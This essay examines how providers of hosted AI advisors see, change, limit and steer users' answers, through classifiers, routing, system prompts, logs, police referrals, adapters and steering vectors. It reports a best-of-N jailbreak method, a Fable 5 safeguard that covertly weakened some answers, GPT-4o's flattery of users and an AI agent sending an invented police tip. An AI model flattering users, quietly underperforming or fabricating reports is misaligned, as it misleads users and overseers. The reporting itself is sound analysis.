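# Provider control over a hosted AI advisor open to the whole public

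## How a hosted AI advisor works and who controls each part

A hosted AI advisor is a service that answers people's questions over the internet, usually through an app or a web page. The provider is the company or public body that runs the service and decides how it behaves. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known example, and Claude, made by Anthropic, is another. Users type questions and get answers in ordinary language, and all the processing happens on servers that the provider owns or rents.

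OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives the latest figures, from a company briefing on December 2, as more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, so only about one user in twelve pays. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, put ChatGPT's volume of search-like questions at a fifth of Google's. OpenAI did not explain that comparison, and the analytics firm Ahrefs had estimated about 12 percent from mid-2025 data. Fry also said that people who once came for writing and coding help now ask about their health and money, which may be more telling than the volume.

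### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit because the boiler broke. Her phone sends the message to the provider's servers, where software looks up her account. The account determines which models she can use, how many messages she has left and which features she gets in her country. Until December, for example, OpenAI did not offer its always-on "dots" agents in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. The account can also matter later, when the provider decides what to block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the factors the company considers in that decision.

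The next part is a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that inspects requests or answers and can block or reroute them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, and they cover everything the model reads, including what the service remembers from earlier conversations. Most requests pass, but a narrow set goes to a weaker model or gets no answer. Some of those are harmless, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, and the user sees the change. Governments can be involved in this step. After a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier while "working closely with the government", according to its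 *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

A classifier will not flag a tenant's question about a deposit dispute, so the question goes on to routing, the automatic rule that decides which model answers. Some routing depends on how sensitive the subject is. OpenAI explains in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it sends the parts of conversations that show acute distress to models it considers better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that nobody notifies the user. Other routing is about cost, because the strongest models are slow and expensive to run, so the tenant could get an answer from a cheaper one. According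 to TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think*, each mode on ChatGPT's menu may correspond to any of several models, and the user may never learn which one replied.

The provider adds other text before the user's question when sending it to the chosen model. This text includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually can't see, which might tell the model to keep answers short or to recommend a lawyer. If she reaches the model through her bank's app, the bank may have written a system prompt as well. The provider may also add notes from her past conversations and pages that its software picks from a web search. Anyone with the right access can edit a system prompt in a minute, without retraining the model.

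The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the provider set by training on text. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The weights assign probabilities to possible next words, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The choice is normally partly random, so the same question can produce different wording twice in a row, and a user who notices a difference cannot easily tell whether the model has changed. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, retrain it or replace it. Providers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so users can run the model without relying on the provider, but they give up some capability and need their own hardware.

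A second filter may check the answer as it is sent and cut it off or replace it. Finally, the provider stores the exchange in a query log, which records what users asked, what the model answered and the attached account data. The tenant can read her own history but cannot see who else reads it.

| Step | Who can alter it | What the user would notice | Power it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Provider; governments, by law | A refusal or limit, often without the reason | Seeing, limiting |
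| Safety classifier | Provider, sometimes with a government | A notice, if the provider shows one | Limiting, changing |
| Routing | Provider | Often nothing unless she asks | Changing |
| System prompt and added text | Provider; a firm that builds on its model | Usually nothing | Changing, steering |
| Weights | Provider | A new version name at most | Changing, steering |
| Output filter | Provider | A cut-off answer, though not a reworded one | Changing, limiting |
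| Query log | Provider | Her own history only | Seeing |

### Four powers, two of them old

The last column can be summarized as four powers. The provider can see every question, because its machines normally need the readable text to answer. It can change an answer, so that the tenant gets something different from what the unaltered model would have told her. It can limit or end access. And it can steer, which means influencing what people believe or do through small choices of emphasis and omission across many answers. A user might catch a changed answer by asking somewhere else, but steering is harder to catch because no single answer reveals it and each one may be true.

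Providers decide how much of this users can see. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologized for a Fable 5 safeguard that altered some answers without notice and replaced it with a visible switch of models.

Seeing and limiting are familiar from older networks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied how states turn international networks into instruments of pressure. Their account starts with businesses that want efficiency. New members of a network tend to join where most others already are, the busiest intermediaries learn the most, and after a while a few hubs carry nearly everything. Leaving is then hard for any one member. SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment messages, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with legal authority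 over such a hub gains two things that the hub's builders never planned to hand it. Farrell and Newman call them the panopticon effect, which is the ability to collect the information that passes through, and the chokepoint effect, which is the ability to cut others off. (A chokepoint on its own means the place itself, where most traffic must pass and one party can watch, alter or stop it.)

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) argues that a state needs both authority over a network's hub and laws and agencies that let it use the hub. It may have the laws and agencies to collect information through the hub but not to cut others off from it, or the reverse. The paper judged that the United States could oblige internet companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut off other countries. Similarly, a government that can get at an advisor's query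 log cannot necessarily order the provider to drop a user.

The comparison with SWIFT is limited because a bank needs other banks to be on the network, whereas the tenant gets the same advice whether or not her neighbours use the same app. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude markets with many suppliers and no need for a shared network. Expense is the main pressure pushing advisors toward a few providers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a loop in which computing power makes better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. He adds that rival products may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so even a wide choice of advisors can depend on a few owners. The hub argument therefore seems stronger for the underlying infrastructure than for the apps people see.

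Hub theory does not cover changing and steering. An advisor's provider can do both because it runs the system that writes the messages, whereas SWIFT carries messages that banks wrote.

### The same advice for everyone

One argument for opening a hosted AI advisor to the whole public is that it would spread power rather than concentrate it. If an AI gave better advice than any human expert and only one company or government could consult it, everyone else would negotiate, invest and vote at a disadvantage. If everyone could consult it, a tenant would have advice as good as her landlord's, a small firm could plan as well as a large one, and a voter could check a minister's figures.

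Part of this is plausible, and it is already happening on a small scale with advice that is merely good. But access is still unequal, since Dots come only with paid plans and OpenAI has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. Even if perfect access put the tenant and her landlord on equal terms, the provider would still have more power than either. It could read what each of them asked, decide what each of them heard, and consult the model itself without the filters it applies to the public. Universal adoption would make this worse in one respect, because more people's questions and advice would pass through a single advisor.

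In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word oracle for an AI that only answers questions. He contrasts it with a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which pursues long-range aims by itself. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom notes that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked exactly as intended, and that it is no longer obvious which type is safest once the comparison includes dependence on a single human. Much of the writing on oracles concerns the danger from the machine. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper, examines methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow design, but solving them would still leave open who controls the oracle.

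Bostrom's chapter gives two more reasons to doubt this hope. He thinks that whoever can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI, so the provider would own much more than the answers it shares. The boundaries between types of AI are also blurry. OpenAI's dots already act without a prompt, and in the US they can pay for purchases, though the user confirms each payment. An advisor that also handles someone's email and shopping lets its provider see more of that person's life and gives it more ways to influence them.

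### When private control becomes serious

None of this makes every provider a menace, and Marciniak is careful about that. He says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights, and that large firms can make sophisticated tools widely available. His paper is a narrative review framed around the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and makes no attempt to measure the harm. What it offers is a test. A firm exercises what he calls private governance when its terms and technical choices settle socially important matters that the people affected can hardly negotiate, such as how long it keeps data, which content it accepts and when it suspends an account. The risk is greatest when four conditions coincide:

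- the service is important for taking part in economic or social life;
- the provider is difficult to replace;
- its decisions are opaque;
- no effective review is available.

Today's advisors meet these unevenly. Their importance is growing as people ask them more questions about health and money. Grey and Segerie (2025) forecast in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that taking part in society may come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations, much as it has come to require a phone number, which is a fair precedent. An advisor can still be replaced, since several providers compete. Opacity varies by company and even by month, as the Fable 5 episode showed. On review, Anthropic invites feedback about blocked requests and uses it to adjust the classifiers, which helps future users more than the person just turned away. Marciniak also observes that this kind of control can affect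 people's rights even when a particular answer is accurate. For example, a provider whose advisor was always right could still lock someone out without giving a reason.

### Room for slant

A toy model gives a rough idea of how far a provider could bias its advice before users would do better to leave. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let q_host be what the hosted advisor's honest advice is worth to the tenant, and q_alt what the next best option is worth, whether that is a rival service, a model on her own computer or a human adviser. Let s be what switching would cost her in trouble and lost history, and b what she loses because the provider slants the advice. If she can see the slant, she stays as long as

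q_host − b ≥ q_alt − s

which rearranges to

b ≤ q_host − q_alt + s

The right-hand side is the most the provider can slant the advice before she leaves. With q_host at 100, q_alt at 80 and s at 5, it is 25. At a slant of 25 she gets 75 whether she stays or leaves, and at 26 she leaves. That 75 is less than the 80 she would have had by starting with the alternative. She gains nothing from the better advisor because the provider has used the whole advantage for its own purposes.

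The provider's room to slant its advice depends heavily on how much better its advisor is than the alternative. If the hosted advisor is worth 200 and the alternative 80, the room is 125, which is more than the original advisor's entire worth of 100. Superhuman advice from a single source can therefore leave the provider a great deal of room. If the hosted advisor is worth 100 and the alternative 95, the room shrinks to 10. An equally good alternative still leaves 5, the switching cost. Rivals only help if they are honest, too. If the alternative is worth 80 and has a slant of its own worth 10, the first provider's room grows from 25 to 35.

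s also varies between users. Someone with two years of saved conversations has more to lose by moving than someone who signed up last week. The provider holds the conversation logs, so it could in principle estimate these differences and give more slanted advice to the users least likely to leave.

All of this assumes that the tenant can see the bias. Suppose instead that the provider slants the advice by 40 and she notices only 5 of it. She values the service at 95 and would get 75 by leaving, so she stays, although she is really getting 60. The inequality no longer restrains the provider, and only the risk of detection does. A provider that cared only about its own gain would slant whenever the gain exceeded p × L, where p is the chance that somebody finds out and L is what the provider would then lose. If L is 1,000 and p is 1 percent, it would choose any hidden slant that gained it more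 than 10. At 10 percent, the threshold is 100. This is the pessimistic case, because real providers have scruples, staff who might talk and laws to obey.

Better advice probably lowers p. A tenant who could check the answer herself would have had less need to ask. *Superintelligence 15* describes a related problem with an AI that previews its plans for a human to approve. The preview has to leave out nearly everything, so the human notices a bad detail only if the AI draws attention to it. Someone who compares thousands of answers is more likely to notice a bias than any single user, since a bias that is invisible in one reply about a boiler may show up across all the replies about landlords.

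## What providers record and who reads it

Only the provider always has thousands of answers to compare, because its query log stores them. Each entry holds the tenant's question and the reply, and can also hold her account details and any file she uploaded, such as a photo of her lease. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting, part of its argument was how much the company already knew about the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* lists, for both of the attacker's accounts, a name, an email address, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and a general location worked out from the IP addresses.

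The record can include information the user never typed. The service may save notes about users for later conversations and guess at traits they haven't mentioned. OpenAI predicts which users are under 18, and according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it is working to give that group stricter limits on violence and weapons information even when their chats show no violent intent. If a tenant connects her email or browser, the assistant can read what it finds there, and whatever it uses to answer her may also be recorded. That could include letters from her landlord, who never agreed to this. In TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*, the data lawyer Phil James warns that people forget that data-protection law can also cover what they type about others, and that deleting someone's name doesn't always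 make them unidentifiable.

### How long the record lasts

Consumers cannot negotiate the terms, which differ by provider. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then aimed to erase it within 30 days. Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months unless the user chose another period, but it could keep conversations for up to three years if its reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept Claude conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them and for about 30 days otherwise. It had introduced the five-year period that August. All three companies let users opt out of having their conversations used for training.

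Businesses can negotiate how much a provider stores, and many had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and required 30 days of storage on every platform that offers them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

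Anthropic's reason for retaining data was safety. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. It has the same problem with espionage spread over several accounts, and with a thief using a company's stolen login, who looks like an employee until someone compares the account's activity from one week to the next.

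Customers in regulated industries accepted much of this but still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring business customers without keeping their prompts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's replacement, which keeps the 30-day period but lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but any warning goes to the customer's staff. Anthropic said it would introduce this in phases, beginning in the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, its *Covered Models* page offers eligible firms zero retention, which Anthropic can modify or withdraw.

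| Who is using Fable 5 | Where the chats are stored | For how long | Who reads a flagged chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on a consumer plan | With Anthropic | At least 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| A business on standard terms | With Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model | At least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| A business with temporary zero retention | Nowhere | Not at all | Nobody, though live classifiers still run |
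| A business that opts into the new safeguards | In its own cloud account | A rolling window | Its own staff |

Anthropic says it designed the new arrangement with more than 100 customers, and that its conversations included every US bank that regulators class as systemically important. These customers can refuse to buy, which gives them leverage that the tenant lacks, and she does not get the better terms.

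### Who reads it

Software scans nearly everything, using tools that *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists as including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files against fingerprints of known illegal material. When one of these tools flags a conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, so one alarming sentence can lead them to examine much of someone's history. OpenAI says these reviewers have limited access and work within secure systems.

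Anthropic gives more detail about its controls for the business customers affected by the June rule. By default, its staff cannot read these customers' stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These are good rules, but outsiders cannot verify that Anthropic follows them.

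Outside contractors may also read chats. Konnath (2026) reported in Law360 that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on September 16, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on the claim. Contractor review is not unusual in the industry. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, contractors reviewing Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and the edited results, and some of the material was sexual or disturbing. Their job was to judge whether the output was accurate, so human review is not limited to suspicious chats.

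A provider can analyze conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool it described publicly in 2024, to learn how people use Claude. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model then writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts see the summaries rather than the chats. The first published study covered a million conversations. Anthropic has also used Clio for safety work, with the results still linked to accounts. The privacy-preserving form protects individuals fairly well, but it doesn't limit what the provider learns about its users as a group.

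### What the chats reveal when someone puts them together

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's investigators, whose report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banning the account of one person linked to Chinese law enforcement. After Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister, criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, this user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit her. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

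The user had also been bringing in regular reports on a wider programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. From these, OpenAI pieced together an account of a secret police operation. According to one report, it had 300 operators in a single province. Others mentioned more than 300 foreign platforms, and the reports together described over 100 tactics, including spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos of a living dissident. The user also named the open-weight models that the teams were running on their own machines.

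OpenAI then checked what it could against the open internet. A hashtag from the status report had appeared on several sites from late October, and Voice of America had reported the fake obituary in 2023. OpenAI found no public trace of many other claims. An official describing his unit's work also has reasons to exaggerate, so the staffing figures are weaker evidence than the existence of the campaign. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed, since the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Still, a user's request for help with his paperwork gave an American company details of a Chinese police operation.

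A scam network in Cambodia exposed itself in much the same way. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse their accounts and write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. OpenAI could see the network's departments, staffing and rough income of thousands of dollars a day, though it could not verify the sums. Some workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's inquiry into AI-written social media posts led it to a fake think tank with its own "sovereignty" index.

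These are all cases of people breaking the rules, and OpenAI published what it found. They show that chats contain enough information to be mined for profit or political advantage, though not that any provider has done this to ordinary customers. By combining many users' chats, a provider could learn things that no single user had told it. Suppose 2,000 employees of one company use the same advisor, and in a normal week five of them ask about severance pay. If 80 ask in the same week, the company is probably about to cut jobs, and the provider could know before the shareholders do. A merger might show up as lawyers, bankers and accountants in different firms all asking about the same two companies. Before an election, the provider could see which worries were spreading in which towns, and which arguments people came back to ask about.

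Anthropic's safety argument and the intelligence value of logs both depend on the fact that many requests together reveal things that no single request does. A provider that can detect a spy working across ten accounts can also detect a merger. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will, but a provider could learn about the severance questions by counting them, without training on them. The banks' insistence on reviewing flags themselves suggests that they take the risk seriously. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material and non-public information.

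### When the provider calls the police

Providers also act on what they read. In Lee County, Florida, a woman wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the chat, a reviewer read it, and the company told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge. She said she had been using Claude as a diary. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* counts at least three such conversations that reached police since August. In another, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, and police made no arrest after the company reported him. OpenAI had reported a Florida man to the FBI after he wrote to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including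 written threats to kill and got eight years' probation.

The Florida law covers threats made in a way that another person may view. Someone writing to a machine might think nobody will see the message, so the prosecution may depend partly on Anthropic's staff being able to read chats. If so, the company's review process would both uncover the threat and help make it a crime. The court had not settled these questions when the case was reported.

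The opposite complaint comes from Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that reviewers recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened another. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologized for not alerting the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that one of his executives disputes part of the plaintiffs' account of who made the decision.

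In its defence, OpenAI says the chats did not meet its threshold. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning. He added that the company's legal experts make these judgements and that the process has improved. By April 2026 OpenAI was describing a flexible test, under which a threat can count as imminent and credible even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon and a time.

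British Columbia claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That may be true, but nobody outside the company and the police can judge it well, because OpenAI gave the chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting and, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, refused to show them to the province. OpenAI's privacy policy for Canada let OpenAI decide whether to share the data to protect the public.

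OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the number rose or fell, or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI reports child abuse material through a separate and much larger channel. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes such reports to police. One user can account for several reports.

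### Whether the logging is worth it

A rough calculation with invented rates shows why referrals are difficult to get right. Suppose one in ten million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack, which makes 120 people. If a detector catches 90 percent of them, or 108, and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless users, it still flags about 12,000 harmless people every week. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous, so sending every flag to the police would be useless and cruel. Human reviewers can reduce the number, but only by reading what thousands of harmless people wrote at their worst moments. Raising the threshold spares more of those people but misses more attackers, possibly including the one at Tumbler Ridge.

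Logging is easiest to justify on safety grounds when the harm is severe and the signs are spread over time. ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi plan, but OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only by comparing that request with one made weeks later. Without logs, OpenAI would have had less information in June 2025 and nothing to give the police afterwards.

The case against begins with the fact that many people may not know who can read their chats. TechRadar cites a survey in which up to 75 percent of respondents didn't know that police could subpoena them. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, ran the survey, so the figure needs some caution, but the woman with the diary is not unusual. Courts, thieves or the provider's next owner could also use stored chats in ways nobody had in mind when they were stored. An AI's mistakes can reach the police too. Anthropic disclosed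 that during testing one of its own AI agents sent an invented witness tip to a police murder-tip portal. People who know all this may stop asking about the things they most need advice on, such as violent thoughts they don't want to act on.

Providers would meet many of these objections by storing less, keeping it for a shorter time, and recording each time a person looks at it. Anthropic already promises roughly that to some businesses. Its newer arrangement goes further, but it is hard to extend to the public because someone other than the provider must receive the warning. A bank can review its own employee's flagged chat, but the tenant has no security department to do so. Sending the warning to her would defeat its purpose, so someone else has to read the chat, and at present that is the provider.

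## How a provider can change the answers

Besides recording what the tenant asks, the provider can change what she reads in six main ways. It can edit the system prompt, train the model further, attach a small extra module called an adapter, or use a steering vector to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It can also send her question to a weaker model or choose which web pages the model reads before answering. The times below are rough estimates for a company with its own engineers.

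| Means | Time to take effect | Smallest group it can single out | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes | One request | The new text, if the provider publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Further training | Days to weeks | Everyone who gets that version | A new version name, or a general change in behaviour |
| Adapter | Hours or days to train, then immediate | One request | Different answers |
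| Steering vector | Hours to find, then immediate | One request | Different answers, sometimes clumsy ones |
| Routing | Minutes | One request | A notice, if the provider shows one |
| Search sources | Minutes | One request | The pages cited, though not the ones left out |

### Editing the instructions

The provider's software builds a new system prompt for each request, so the provider can add an instruction for all users, one country or one account. If it told the advisor to suggest mediation before court in disputes over rental deposits, thousands of tenants might give up good claims, while each reply would still read like sensible advice. Once the provider deleted the instruction, only its own records would show that it had existed, unless someone outside had saved the text.

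Providers edit system prompts to fix problems quickly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by editing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service, and left the deeper fix to the training of future models. People who use the same model through another company's app do not automatically get the prompt edit.

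One employee can make such an edit, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found twice in 2025. Its assistant, Grok, answers people on the social network X. In February, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the line. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

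Review does not help when the company itself wants the edit. In July xAI gave Grok new instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and Grok was soon posting praise of Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the code that feeds the model, which it said had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model. People caught all three changes because they were crude. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, its effects would have reached fewer people and seemed much less odd.

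Even an edit made for a good reason can let a provider influence what the model says about the provider itself. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 under US export controls. The suspension happened after the model's training data ended, so Claude might deny it without the notice. The passage gives the dates and tells Claude to confirm them, to describe the export controls fairly without offering opinions, to look for newer information when it can search, and to refer users who want more detail to Anthropic's own statement. The wording is fair and public. But a user who asks Claude about a dispute between Anthropic and the government gets an answer shaped by instructions from one of the parties, and a provider could use the same method to mislead users.

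Prompts give a provider only limited control. A model may follow an instruction unevenly, and users sometimes talk it into repeating the hidden text. Changing the model's own calculations avoids the second problem, because there is no text to repeat.

### Changing the model

Further training adjusts the model's weights. Engineers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, or score its answers and reinforce the high-scoring ones, and then test the result before release. Training can change the model more deeply than a prompt can, including habits that no instruction mentions. It is also slower than changing a prompt, and less precise, because everyone who uses that version shares one set of weights and a change meant for one habit can affect others.

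In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT more flattering. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, and users soon posted replies in which ChatGPT praised terrible business ideas and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI explained publicly that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

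The repair showed that editing a prompt is much faster than replacing a model. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the older model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. Many of them noticed the flattery because it was so heavy. A milder version could have lasted much longer, since users in the trial had apparently liked the flattering model.

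An adapter is a cheaper form of further training. Engineers call the general method parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT. In its most common form, they leave a table of the model's original weights, W, untouched and add the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the adapter's matrices B and A are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. Its small size makes it quick to train and lets a server keep many adapters beside one large model and choose among them for each request. The tenant and her landlord could believe they are consulting the same model while the server uses a different adapter for each. Someone who inspected only the original weights would find no change.

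A steering vector needs no training at all. As the model processes text, it represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can run the model on texts that show some trait, such as caution, and on similar texts that don't, and subtract one set of average activations from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that corresponds roughly to the trait. The provider can then add it to the activations, h, while the model writes an answer:

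h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the effect. A positive value makes the answers more cautious, a negative value makes them less cautious, and zero turns the effect off. The provider can choose α separately for each request, so this method is the easiest to adjust by degrees. Its weakness is that it can have side effects, because a direction rarely captures only one trait and a strong push can make the text incoherent. In a research experiment, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from internal signs that it was being graded, and the model's way of communicating in coding tasks also changed.

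### Choosing the model and the sources

Routing requests to a weaker model can measurably lower performance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but at launch Fable 5 handed flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0 for Mythos 5, 84.3 for Fable 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to Fable 5's safeguards, including the switch to the older model. It said at launch that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no switch, so most users would rarely have encountered one.

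A provider can quickly change the rules for when a question is sent to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after Fable 5's release but got a normal reply by the time the article was finished. Anthropic later loosened the biology rules further, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch. Routing normally weakens an answer without tilting it in a chosen direction, unless the provider has prepared the second model to do that.

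Control of search sources is better suited to tilting answers. Suppose the tenant asks about this year's deposit rules. If the search software no longer returned the tenants' union's guide, the model would work from whatever remained, perhaps a guide from the landlords' association. It could summarize that guide accurately and still leave her badly informed. The links under the answer let her check the pages the model used, but she has no list of the pages the software left out. The February edit to Grok's prompt was an attempt to do the same thing through instructions.

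### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The Fable 5 safeguard for which Anthropic apologized in June 2026 could use several of these means. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the controversial passage. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would be less effective on requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as those about systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. In other sensitive areas, Fable 5 told the user and passed the question to Opus 4.8. For requests about building frontier models, it would keep answering while Anthropic weakened its answers without telling the user, "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient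 fine-tuning (PEFT)."

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent only a proportional share of the traffic, about 0.1 percent, the safeguard would have affected some 30 percent of their requests. Companies that build AI probably send far more than a proportional share, so the true figure was probably lower, but it was still much higher than 0.03 percent.

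Anthropic said it feared that Claude would speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the firms most willing to ignore those terms. This safety reason is hard to separate from Anthropic's commercial interest. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing little more than a week before, and it used the term "competitive use safeguards" for these measures in a system card heading.

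The secrecy also had a technical motive. Willison (2026) quotes the company's later explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard doesn't show them whether a rewording worked, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

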